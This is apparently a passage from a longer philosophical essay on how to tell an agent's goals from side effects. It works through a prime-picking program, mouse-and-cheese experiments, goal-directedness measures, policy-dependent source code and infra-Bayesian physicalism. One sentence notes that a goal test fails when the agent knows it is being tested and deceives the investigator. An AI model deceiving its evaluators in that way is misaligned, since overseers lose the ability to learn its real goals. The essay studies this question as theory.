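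## Changing inputs, information or training instead

When a user offers the prime-picking program 27 and 29, it can only return 29, which can only be prime. But the user can offer it other numbers, such as 25 and 31. The program looks for divisors from 2 to 5, as before. It rejects 25 because 5 × 5 = 25, finds no divisor for 31 and returns 31.

The number 29 is both prime and a sum of two squares. The number 25 is a sum of two squares (16 + 9) but not prime, and 31 is prime but not a sum of two squares. A program that picked numbers for being sums of two squares would have returned 25. So primality is the goal and being a sum of two squares is a side effect. We can conclude this without supposing anything false about arithmetic.

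Other tests also replace an impossible supposition with a change that an investigator could actually make. She might change what the agent is told about its situation, the conditions of its design or training, or a part of its machinery. With each test, she answers a slightly different question from the one we started with.

### Offering other numbers

The original test couldn't distinguish the two properties because 29 necessarily has both. Stalnaker and Lewis both held the *modal theory*, which Marshall (2022) defends against a well-known objection in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*. According to this theory, two facts are the same if neither could hold without the other, so 29's being prime and its being a sum of two squares are one fact. But two properties are the same only if nothing could have one without the other, and 25 and 31 each have just one of these two.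 So a philosopher who thinks the question about 29 was empty can still accept the answer we get from other numbers.

One pair of numbers is rarely enough to show how a program chooses between them. In both pairs so far, the program returned the second number, which was also the larger, so it could have been choosing by position or by size. Given 23 and 25, it returns 23, which rules out both explanations.

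Larger numbers make the program's goal less clear. From 6 to 48, the numbers with no divisor from 2 to 5 are exactly the primes, but 49 is 7 × 7 and the program never tries 7. If we offer it 49 and 53, it returns 49. We could say that the program picks numbers for lacking small divisors, or that it picks them for being prime but uses a method that fails on some larger numbers. The second description treats returning 49 as a mistake, like watering plastic plants that you think are real, but the program has no belief about 49 that we could correct.

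Also, we can learn about the program's choice between 27 and 29 from what it does with other numbers only if it treats this pair like any other. A programmer could add a line that says "if the numbers are 27 and 29, return the one that is a sum of two squares". The new program gives the same output as the old one for every possible pair, so no input can reveal that it now picks 29 because 29 is a sum of two squares.

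A lookup table is a more extreme case. There are 43 numbers from 6 to 48, so a programmer could list all 43 × 43 = 1,849 ordered pairs and write the right answer next to each. The table never divides anything, but it passes every test on these numbers that the original program passes. If it picks 29 because 29 is prime, that is only because the person who wrote the list chose 29 for that reason.

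Some programs take no input at all. Here is one that returns 29:

```
Start at 25 and count upwards.
Return the first number with no divisor from 2 to 5.
```

We can turn one of the program's numbers into an input, but we have to choose which. If we change the 25 to 30, the program returns 31, which is prime but not a sum of two squares, and this suggests that it picks primes. If we instead change the 5 to 4, it returns 25, which is a sum of two squares but not prime, and this suggests that it picks sums of two squares. The first change seems right, because the 25 looks like data and the 5 looks like part of the method. But that is our reading of the program, since the numbers aren't labeled in its text.

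Two properties may also coincide on every input. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so testing a program on triangles can't show whether it picks equilateral ones for their sides or their angles. Quadrilaterals could show this, since a rectangle can have unequal sides and a rhombus can have unequal angles, but a program that accepts only triangles can't be tested on them. On the modal theory there is nothing to find out, because being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle are the same property. Anyone who rejects the theory has to look inside the program to find out which property it acts for.

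### Telling the agent that its plan will fail

If an agent understands messages, we can leave its situation alone and tell it something about that situation. In a thought experiment called the Intentional Agency Experiment, an investigator suspects a small robot of having a certain goal. The robot has a fixed list of possible actions, and the investigator has a causal model of its world. She proceeds in rounds:

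1. She asks the robot to choose an action. If it doesn't choose the one that gives the suspected goal the highest chance, she concludes that it doesn't have that goal, and stops.
2. If it does choose that action, she tells it that the action has no chance of achieving the goal, and lets it choose again.
3. If it now chooses the best of the remaining actions, she tells it that this one is hopeless too, and carries on in the same way until it makes a choice that doesn't fit the goal.

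The robot gets credit for more agency with each round it passes, so the result is a matter of degree.

This test repeats the prevention version of the counterfactual test, ruling out one action at a time. Suppose Alice can use the hose, carry water in a can or ask a neighbour, and the hose is the most reliable and the neighbour the least. If we tell her the hose is broken, she fetches the can. If we then tell her the can leaks, she rings the neighbour. The first switch shows that she won't use a useless hose, and the later ones leave little doubt about what she wanted the hose for. The first switch also rules out the suspicion that she waters to raise her bill, because leaving every tap in the house running would raise it more than using the can.

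The first round is too strict for anyone with more than one concern. Alice might give the plants an even better chance by hiring a gardener, but she doesn't because of the cost. The investigator would then have to conclude that she doesn't care whether they grow. The experiment's author suggests accepting choices that are close to the best and allowing for limited thinking time, which helps with poor judgement but not with competing goals. The author also acknowledges that the model fails if the agent knows about the test and tries to deceive the investigator.

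Ants don't understand messages, so to find out whether an ant is heading for some sugar or just wandering, the author proposes blocking its route and seeing whether it goes round. An obstacle is an imperfect substitute for a message. If the ant gets past it, that doesn't show that the ant chose a different action, because the obstacle may have failed to make its original action hopeless. In the ideal version, the ant would consider a world where it takes its usual route and an omnipotent being keeps it from the sugar at the last moment.

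One reader objected that a rock in a bowl also seems to pass, since it heads for the bottom wherever we release it. The reader also doubted that the experiment could distinguish a rock that could float but chose to roll from one that can only roll. We know that real rocks have no choice because we understand physics and see nothing in them that could lift them. The author replied that a rock, even one that is balanced on a peak and might fall either way, has no actions in the required sense, because we can't ask it what it would do in a hypothetical situation. But the author added that a human described deterministically enough has no actions either, so the experiment makes sense only under a coarser description that leaves room for alternatives.

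That concession seems larger than necessary. The robot could be a deterministic program that receives the investigator's messages as input. Its choice in the second round is then its output on a longer input, which is no harder to explain than its returning 31 when offered 25 and 31. The rock fails because no message changes where it rolls. The coarser description matters when the investigator ranks the actions, because she has to work out what each would lead to, including those the robot won't take. To do this she sets the action by hand in her causal model, which can bring back the difficulties about copies and predictors.

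Messages stop working when they contradict mathematics that the agent can check. If we tell Alice that the hose is broken, she can't refute us just by thinking. But suppose a program tends a simulated garden and has the simulation's source code. We tell it that watering produces no growth. It runs the simulation's code, finds that watering does produce growth, and goes on watering. By the prevention version, growth would then count as a side effect, even though the program kept watering because it had confirmed that the plants would grow. An agent that trusted our message as firmly as its own proofs would be no easier to test, because it would accept a contradiction, from which anything follows.

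A less capable agent is easier to test in this way. If we tell it that a certain 300-digit prime is composite, and it can't check, it may believe us and pick another number. That is good evidence that it wanted a prime. The message is necessarily false, but we can still send it and the agent can still believe it.

### The mouse, the ice and the cheese

Agents can also learn from experience that their actions have different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly may stop the water, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

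Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the probability is

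0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

A mouse that wants cheese and knows the odds will therefore choose right. If we reverse the odds for the cheese, the two results swap and the mouse should choose left. Making the ice more slippery also changes the best choice:

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance of cheese on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
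| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the last two rows the mouse usually slips, so it does best by choosing the side where the cheese probably isn't.

The mouse has to know about a change to adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changing a variable's value from changing the rule that produces the value. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, changes only where the cheese is. But if we move it in most rounds of a long series, the mouse can learn the new odds.

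A further experiment shows what the mouse values. We hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and then change the ice. If the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese, it will stop responding to the ice. If it still responds, it values being in a particular square for its own sake.

In the second check, we put the mouse in the same square whichever way it chooses, and then move the cheese. If the mouse still switches sides to follow the cheese, it is reacting to the cheese, not choosing for the sake of what its choice brings about. This check would help with the simulated user in Compagno and Zennaro's work, who kept turning on a heater that did nothing.

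Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such experiments identify every decision and goal in a system. For example, agents must make the best choice after every change and must not switch policies when nothing is at stake. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

That last condition rules out our original problem. Suppose one variable is the number a program returns and another is whether that number is prime. No one can change how the second depends on the first. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to avoid such pairs, because no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another.

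A reader objects that this advice is too strong in a comment on a post summarising the paper, also titled *Discovering Agents*. The reader argues that reasoners with limited resources may do better with a model that contains logical inconsistencies than with one that leaves out the variables responsible. This may be true of prediction, but the goal test relies on experiments, and no experiment could make 29 composite. One of the paper's authors says in the same discussion that the experiments needn't be practical, but that someone must be able to carry them out in principle.

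For the prime-picking program, the nearest possible experiment is to change what the user does with the answer. If she has been paying for primes and starts paying for composite numbers instead, the program still returns primes.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

So neither the prime-picking program nor a thermostat is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. If someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the replacement, they would probably have built a thermostat that switched the machine on when the room was hot. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent.

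They take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a program's policy according to the rewards its actions earn. The policy usually stops changing once training ends. A trained policy of always going right therefore stays the same when the cheese moves to the left. Retraining in the new conditions would produce a policy that goes left, so the training process passes the test even though the trained policy does not.

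The result is less clear if the trained program can see the cheese and always chooses that side. If we move the cheese to the left, the program goes left without retraining or any change in its policy. But it can't see the ice, so if we make the program slip three times in four, it still chooses the side with the cheese and usually ends up on the other side.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree in *Agency from a causal perspective*. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. Language models can learn some things from the text of a request, so even a model with a frozen policy may adapt within a conversation.

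Including the creation process in a test can bring in the creators' goals as well as the agent's. In the discussion of the summary post, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects one by its designers. But the designers would also have built a different thermostat if customers had preferred another colour or copper had been more expensive. A test of the thermostat together with its designers will therefore find that they act for sales and low costs as well as warm rooms, which is true of the firm but is little help in understanding the thermostat itself.

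The maker's goal and the product's behaviour can also differ. The programmer who wrote the prime-picking program wanted primes, and if she had expected numbers above 48, she would have made it try larger divisors. A test that includes her therefore shows that the system picks primes, while a test of the finished program alone shows that it picks numbers without small divisors. Predicting what the program will do requires the second result, which correctly implies that it will return 49 when offered 49 and 53.

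More recent work draws the line around agents in different places:

- *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition but adds that the system must be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. That seems to exclude a system that changes only because somebody else redesigns it.
- *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) excludes anything with a fixed policy, such as a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a chosen state. An agent in this sense works out what to do from its goals, observations and memory. A deterministic program can still qualify, since it can produce a new plan for each situation.
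- *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) considers conditions such as having a boundary and a goal, and argues that whether a system meets them depends on the frame of reference we choose. On this view, nobody can say whether a thermostat is an agent without choosing a frame.

Kenton and colleagues accept a similar relativity. Their example is a model with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. Their procedure identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the goal if we instead leave out the variable for correct readings.

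An agent that adapts to enough changes also reveals something about its beliefs. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, a thermostat pursues its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. An agent that kept succeeding however we changed those mechanisms would have to keep track of what each one does. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt make this precise in a theorem about *regret*, the utility an agent loses by following its own policy instead of the best one for the altered environment. If an agent's regret stays small after every change in a large class, its choices determine a causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. The model is approximate when regret is small and exact when regret is zero.

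This could supply the beliefs that Ward and colleagues' subjective definition requires. But *Math for AI safety* presents it as a way to discover an agent's model when we already know its utility, whereas a goal test is supposed to tell us what the agent values. If a mouse on a dry floor goes left, it may want cheese and believe the cheese is on the left, or want to avoid cheese and believe the cheese is on the right.

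### Altering part of the program

An investigator can also change a step inside the program. If she forces the search for divisors to report a divisor for 29, the program returns 0. This shows that the output depends on the report, but it doesn't show what the report is about.

To find that out, we can run the original search as a separate subroutine that takes a number and returns either a divisor or "none". It returns "none" for 31 and 5 for 25, so for numbers of this size its output indicates whether a number is prime, not whether it is a sum of two squares. Together, the two experiments show that the program picked 29 because of an output that indicates whether 29 is prime.

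We can use the same method to distinguish programs that give the same output for every input. In the program with the extra line for 27 and 29, altering the search for divisors doesn't affect that pair, because the extra line handles it first. The lookup table has no search to alter, and changing its entry for 27 and 29 affects only that answer. If we remove 3 and its multiples from the divisors that the original program tries, it accepts 9, 21, 27, 33 and 39 wherever they appear.

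Faulty inputs can also show whether a program checks a triangle's sides or its angles. If it measures the sides, a faulty ruler can make it reject an equilateral triangle, but a faulty protractor makes no difference. The program's maker may still care about the angles and have chosen to measure the sides because that is easier.

The philosopher Elliott Sober described a machine of this kind in 1982. As Marshall explains, it has two detectors. The first lets a piece of wire through only if it forms a closed figure with straight sides, and the second only if it has three angles. A triangle passes both. Sober concluded that the machine lets the triangle out because it is a closed, straight-sided figure with three angles, not because it is one with three sides, although any such figure with three angles must also have three sides. The second detector's behaviour supports him, because it would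 let through an open wire with four straight sides, which has three angles.

Marshall rejects Sober's further conclusion that the two properties must be different. When the triangle reaches the second detector, only its three angles matter, and whether it is closed is as irrelevant as whether it is blue. For wires in general, having three angles and having three sides are different properties, as the open wire shows. So Sober hasn't found two necessarily equivalent facts with different effects. This objection doesn't damage the method, and it explains why testing a part can succeed when testing the whole machine fails. The part can receive wires that the first detector would have stopped.

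The altered machine's behaviour can explain what the original did, even though the two run different programs. This requires that the altered program use the report exactly as the original does, and that the original's output came by way of that report. Every intervention produces a system that differs from the original in some way. We learn why Alice waters her garden by seeing what she does in a garden where nothing can grow, even though that isn't the garden she has. Replacing the program's last line with "return 0" would also make it return 0, but we would learn nothing about primes from this, because the change removes the part that uses the report.

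When we alter a report, the rest of the program may not carry on as before. Another part may use the same subroutine for a different purpose and crash. A second check may also take over if the first returns a strange answer, just as Alice's drip line opens when the hose is blocked. Altering one report then makes no difference, and we would have to alter both.

If another program refers to the agent's text, we also have to decide whether to alter that program's copy. Suppose we alter the agent in the five-and-ten problem so that its search always reports that it found no proof. The agent then takes the $10. But the universe's program works out the payoff from what its own copy of the agent's text returns. If we leave that copy alone, it still returns 5, and the universe pays $5 to an agent that has taken the $10. If we alter both copies, the universe pays $10. The first experiment implies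 that the agent lost nothing by taking the $5, and the second implies that it lost $5.

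## Ascribing goals without supposing a different output

An opponent can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that the program wants to win and working out which move would help it most. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this strategy the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone who takes the *physical stance* instead predicts what the system will do from its construction and the laws of physics.

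Dennett thinks we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. This looks promising for deterministic programs because we compare our predictions with what the program returned, so we never seem to need to suppose that it returned something else.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, such as AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list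 of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation:

1. Describe the system as a *device*, which follows some rule from inputs to outputs. In the most general version, shorter rules start with higher probabilities.
2. Describe it as an *agent*, which has some goal and usually, but not always, takes the best action for that goal.
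3. Work out how probable the observed behaviour is under each description, averaging over all the rules or all the goals.
4. Start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, while under the agent description it is trying to reach one of the balloons. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, its moves are about 940 times as probable under the agent description. When it runs in circles or turns at every wall, the device description fits better. A triangle that takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would be enough, still counts as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach by luck.

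An object can behave perfectly by accident, though. Suppose the triangle is a toy train and its track happens to lead straight to the magenta balloon. It makes the same moves as before, so the calculation gives the same odds of 940 to 1 that it is an agent.

Orseau and colleagues can reply that their probability is meant to depend on what the observer knows. If she can see the track, she should include "follows the track" among the possible rules, and the device description will then do very well. If she can't see it, her mistake is reasonable, and she can discover it by moving the balloon. This is a good answer for the train, but it requires the kind of experiment described in the last section.

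The intentional stance doesn't help with the lookup table from the last section, since "it picks primes" predicts every entry. Like AlphaGo's network, the table is much easier to describe by a goal than by its contents. That description is enough for someone who only wants predictions, but it leaves out the fact that the table returns each answer only because somebody wrote it there.

### A measure of goal-directedness

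MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how well a particular goal predicts what a system does. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For one decision, it works like this:

1. List the actions available in each situation and work out the expected utility of each one, according to the suspected goal.
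2. For any number β, predict that the system takes action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of a in s).
3. Find the β whose predictions fit the system's policy best.
4. Compare these predictions with random guessing.

If β is 0, every action is equally likely. A large positive β makes the best action almost certain, and a large negative β does the same for the worst. MacDermott and colleagues use these predictions because each is the most random policy that achieves its level of expected utility, so using it means assuming as little as possible about the agent apart from how well it does.

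If π is the system's policy, π_β is the prediction for β and n is the number of actions, the measure for one decision is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where E_π is the average over the situations that arise and the actions the system takes. β can also be infinite. With several decisions, we add the terms up before averaging.

In their two-action example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it or away from it. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best β also predicts 80 per cent, and the average logarithm of its predictions is

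0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because it is no more likely to be behaving at random than one that always moves toward it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

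The measure can be read as evidence against randomness. Over ten such decisions, a mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,024, and a mouse that chose at random would do as well once in 1,024 tries. The toy train also gets the maximum score, because it doesn't move at random either. Orseau and colleagues at least compare the goal-based explanation with a mechanical one.

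### The actions a system does not take

To calculate the MEG of the mouse that always gets the cheese, we have to know what would happen if it moved away from the cheese, even though it never does. If someone handed it cheese whichever way it went, both actions would be worth the same, they would be equally probable at every β, and its MEG would be 0. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues also requires knowing what would happen after other moves, since the best move towards a balloon is the one that gets there fastest.

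So even under the intentional stance, whoever builds the model has to decide what would have happened otherwise. This is easy for a mouse, because a causal model shows what follows from each direction it could take. It is harder for two copies of a program that both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the same behaviour can get opposite scores. If we change one player's action and hold the other's fixed, cooperating is always the worse choice for that player, so its signed MEG for its own payoff is −0.69. If we change the output that the players share, cooperating is the better choice and the signed MEG is 0.69.

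The measure does give a reasonable description of the agent in the five-and-ten problem, as long as we treat its action as an input to the universe's program. With the original payoffs, the agent takes the $5 when the $10 pays more, so its signed MEG for money is −0.69, as if it were trying to lose money. But we can also treat the nine combinations of payoffs in the earlier table as nine equally common situations. The agent does as well as possible in eight of them, and its MEG is about 0.20. A program that always took the bill with the higher payoff would get 0.46. (It would not reach 0.69, because both bills pay the same in three of the situations, and those choices provide no evidence.)

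This fits the suggestion that money is a partial goal for the agent. But an agent that made occasional random errors could have the same MEG, so we can't conclude from the MEG alone that this agent ignores what the $10 pays.

### Supposing a different program

Jessica Taylor, who has written about agent foundations, thinks it is a mistake to keep an agent's source code fixed when we imagine the agent acting differently. She describes a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. It remembers feeling that it could have taken action Y. But if it had taken Y with source code A, A would have returned both X and Y, which is impossible.

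Taylor's solution is that if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been something else, such as B, and it would have seen B when it looked. She calls this *policy-dependent source code*. What the robot saw earlier and what it does later both depend on its program, so the robot is wrong to assume that what it saw can't depend on what it does later.

This would also block the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can still prove that a program with its source code takes the $5. But it no longer uses that proof to work out what happens if it takes the $10, because in that case it would be running a different program.

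If the robot had different source code, its programmers must have written something different, and there must have been some reason for that. Demski objected that this only moves the difficulty to an earlier cause. Taylor answered that the chain of changes ends in something that could have been different, such as a random event, the initial state of the universe or the laws of physics. This seems right, and it is an advantage over supposing that A returned Y, which could not have happened in any universe.

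Demski's other, more serious objection concerns an agent that has faced the two bills many times and has learned that the $10 is better. To consider taking the $5, it has to imagine having a program that would take the $5 after that experience. The most likely world with such a program may be very different from ours. Perhaps the $5 bill is worth $100 there. The agent might then take the $5 to be the luckier agent. Demski admits he is guessing at how such an agent would reason.

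Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximizes money and takes the smaller sum anyway. If we learned that an agent had taken the $5, we would conclude that it wasn't maximizing money. Demski argued that the strangeness of the other world shouldn't affect the choice at all. The same problem arose earlier with an agent that had damaged circuits and treated its choice as evidence about its own condition. Taylor accepts that her proposal resembles the case of the smoker who treats quitting as evidence about a lesion.

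Another participant in the discussion proposed changing A as little as possible, so that B is identical except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her idea. The change leaves the rest of the world much as it is, but she notes that an inserted exception is a "stupid" reason to act, which the troll at the bridge could punish.

The smallest change to the prime-picking program would be an extra line that returns 27 when the user offers 27 and 29. With that line, arithmetic stays the same, so 27 is still 3 × 9 and the user doesn't get a prime. We can therefore say that she actually got a prime because the program picked 29. This was unclear when we tried to suppose that the same program had returned 27.

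Policy-dependent source code also gives a definite answer about some copies. If the first player had acted differently, a second player copied from it would also have had different source code, but one that aliens wrote independently would not.

The program with the extra line shows what the original achieved by returning 29, but it is a different program from the one whose goal we want to know. To find out whether the original was aiming to return a prime, we still have to look at its output on other inputs, or at its parts.

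### No fact about what would have happened

Taylor previously held *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise. On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it gets. This differs from vacuism, the view that every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is true.

A nonrealist still has to explain how agents make decisions. On Taylor's account, an agent doesn't know what it will do until it has finished deciding. Until then, it can use material conditionals to work out what follows from each action it might take, and choose on that basis. Once it knows its action, every conditional about the other actions is trivially true and therefore uninformative.

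Agents with different amounts of computing power will therefore disagree about which conditionals are informative. Taylor considers this the main problem with the view, and it makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another's action was good. A commenter replied that there is no serious disagreement, because the agent that knows more is more right. But once an observer has worked out that the prime-picking program returns 29, material conditionals about its returning 27 are uninformative to her, so she can't make the comparison that a less informed agent could.

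Demski would rather express nonrealism with conditional probabilities than with material conditionals. He would treat these probabilities as basic judgements instead of calculating them as ratios, which requires dividing by zero for any action the agent is certain it won't take. This would bring nonrealism close to his own subjective theory.

Nonrealists can keep more of our talk about goals than we might expect. The prime-picking program returns 31 when offered 25 and 31, and this is a fact even if nobody ever offers it those numbers. Demski argued that anyone who treats a program as a function from observations to actions has already accepted facts about what it would do in other situations. Taylor answered that the program's output on another input is a logical fact, not a logical counterfactual. If she is right, a nonrealist can accept everything we learned by changing inputs.

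A nonrealist can also accept facts about what an agent expected while it was deciding, which is what Ward and colleagues' subjective definition requires. She has to give up the claim that the choice made a difference. She can say that the program picks primes and that the user got one, but not that the user wouldn't have gotten one if the program had picked 27.

### Programs whose results are uncertain

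Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel take almost the opposite approach in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They keep the source code fixed and treat its output as uncertain, much as we might treat the weather.

The theory uses a set of probability distributions where ordinary probability theory uses a single one. In episode 14 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022), Kosoy explains that the agent judges each option by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set. This lets the agent be uncertain about something without assigning it a probability.

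In this theory, a hypothesis describes both the physical world and a *computational universe*, which assigns an output to every program. Someone who hasn't worked out what a program returns can leave its output open and still have beliefs about how the physical world depends on it. The *bridge transform* then determines which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if the state of the world reveals something about the program's output.

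Kosoy and Appel work through the case of one program that returns 0 or 1. To illustrate it, suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program returns 1, and with probability 0.2 if it returns 0:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Program returns 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Program returns 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Overlap (the smaller number) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The overlap adds up to 0.3, so the probability that the world is *not* running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp always showed the output, there would be no overlap and the world would certainly be running the program. If the lamp ignored the output, the overlap would be 1 and the world might not be running it. The theory never rules out that a program is running, because a closer look at the world might reveal another detail that depends on the program.

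This gives a formal answer to when a physical process runs a particular program, a question MacAskill thought had no answer. But the answer depends on not knowing the program's output, and on a hypothesis that already specifies what the world would be like for each output. In a discussion of the post, one of its authors says that if we ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes, because we are certain of the result. An observer who has worked out that the prime-picking program returns 29 would have to set this knowledge aside before using the theory to find the program.

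Kosoy and Appel can then compare policies. They ask how much an agent would lose, by some measure of loss, if its source code implemented each policy. An agent takes responsibility only for situations it really reaches, so it doesn't have to answer for copies of itself with fake memories. They define how intelligent a program is, relative to a given measure of loss, as

−log(probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well).

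The program scores 3 bits if one policy in eight does at least as well as it does, and 0 if every policy does.

This rates a program against a goal already chosen. To discover its goal, we could try many measures of loss and see where it scores highest, but we would need to exclude those that fit any program perfectly. For example, every program would score highly on a loss of 0 for doing exactly what that program does and 1 for anything else. MacDermott and colleagues face the same difficulty and mention leaving the program's own actions out of the goal or penalising complicated goals as remedies. Kosoy later used infra-Bayesian physicalism in PreDCA, a proposal for an AI system that would infer its user's utility function and then help the user achieve it.

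The theory also restricts which goals an agent can have. Under Kosoy and Appel's *monotonicity principle*, running more computations can never make things worse, if we ignore what the computations return, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome. A program that shuts down other programs could not have the goal of reducing the amount of computation. Yet people can imagine worlds worse than nothing, and Kosoy and Appel are unsure how to respond to this. They suggest that humans may not reason as the theory requires, that something may be wrong with the theory, or that we should accept its odd consequences.

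### Goals with constant companions

In a dry week, the plants in Alice's garden grow exactly when she waters them, and her bill rises exactly when she waters them. Wanting growth and wanting a higher bill therefore predict the same behaviour. If we see her only in dry weeks, her MEG is 0.69 for both goals.

Suppose half the weeks are rainy. The plants then grow anyway, and Alice, who can see the rain, stays indoors. These are the results if we use whichever utility function fits her behaviour best:

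| What the utility function depends on | Dry weeks only | Half the weeks rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| The bill | 0.69 | 0 |
| Growth and the bill | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Once it rains, the bill alone explains nothing, because someone who wanted a higher bill would water every week. A desire for growth explains why she waters in dry weeks but not why she stays indoors in wet ones. A desire for both growth and a lower bill explains both. So the measure can distinguish a goal from something that usually accompanies it if we observe situations where one occurs without the other. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might reveal which goals appear to predict behaviour only because they accompany the true ones.

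MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, its MEG for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its MEG for the later one. If Alice's watering affects growth only through the moisture in the soil, her MEG for moisture can't be lower than her MEG for growth. This is harmless if means count as goals. But the earliest means is the action itself, and a deterministic policy always has the highest possible MEG for its own actions. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative.

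A change in circumstances, such as rain, can't separate properties that go together by logical necessity. If someone ties the red and green balloons together, the same route is best for reaching either, so Orseau and colleagues' calculation can't show which one the triangle is trying to reach. The goal that starts with the higher probability remains more probable whatever the triangle does.

Giving goals with shorter descriptions a higher starting probability breaks the tie, but for the wrong reason. Suppose that, in some programming language, "return a prime" takes 20 bits to describe and "return a sum of two squares" takes 25. The first goal then starts out 2⁵ = 32 times as probable. Seeing the program pick 29 over 27 leaves the odds at 32 to 1, because both goals predict that choice. The odds would be the same if the program really did look for sums of two squares. The preference for primes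 comes from the language used to describe the goals.

Policy-dependent source code doesn't help either. If the program had been different and had picked 27, the user would have received a number that is neither prime nor a sum of two squares, so the comparison doesn't show which property mattered.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism offers a possible way to separate them, because it allows uncertainty about arithmetic. Suppose a program asks another computer which of two numbers has no small divisor, and picks that number. An observer's hypothesis could leave open which number passes this check and which number is a sum of two squares, without connecting the two. (She assumes that exactly one number has each property.) The program could have followed any of four policies:

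- always pick the first number
- always pick the second number
- pick the number that passes the check
- pick the number that fails it

If the loss depends on the divisor check, only the third policy is safe in the worst case. A policy drawn at random has a one-in-four chance of doing as well, so the program scores 2 bits. If the loss depends on whether the number is a sum of two squares, every policy might pick the wrong number, so all four do equally well and the program scores 0. These scores suggest that the program's goal is to pass the check and that being a sum of two squares is a side effect.

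However, this works only because the observer left out the connection between the two properties. If she adds the fact that, of 27 and 29, the number that passes the check is also the sum of two squares, the third policy is safe either way and the program scores 2 bits for both. She can then no longer tell the program's goal from the side effect, although the program is the same and she has only learned more arithmetic.
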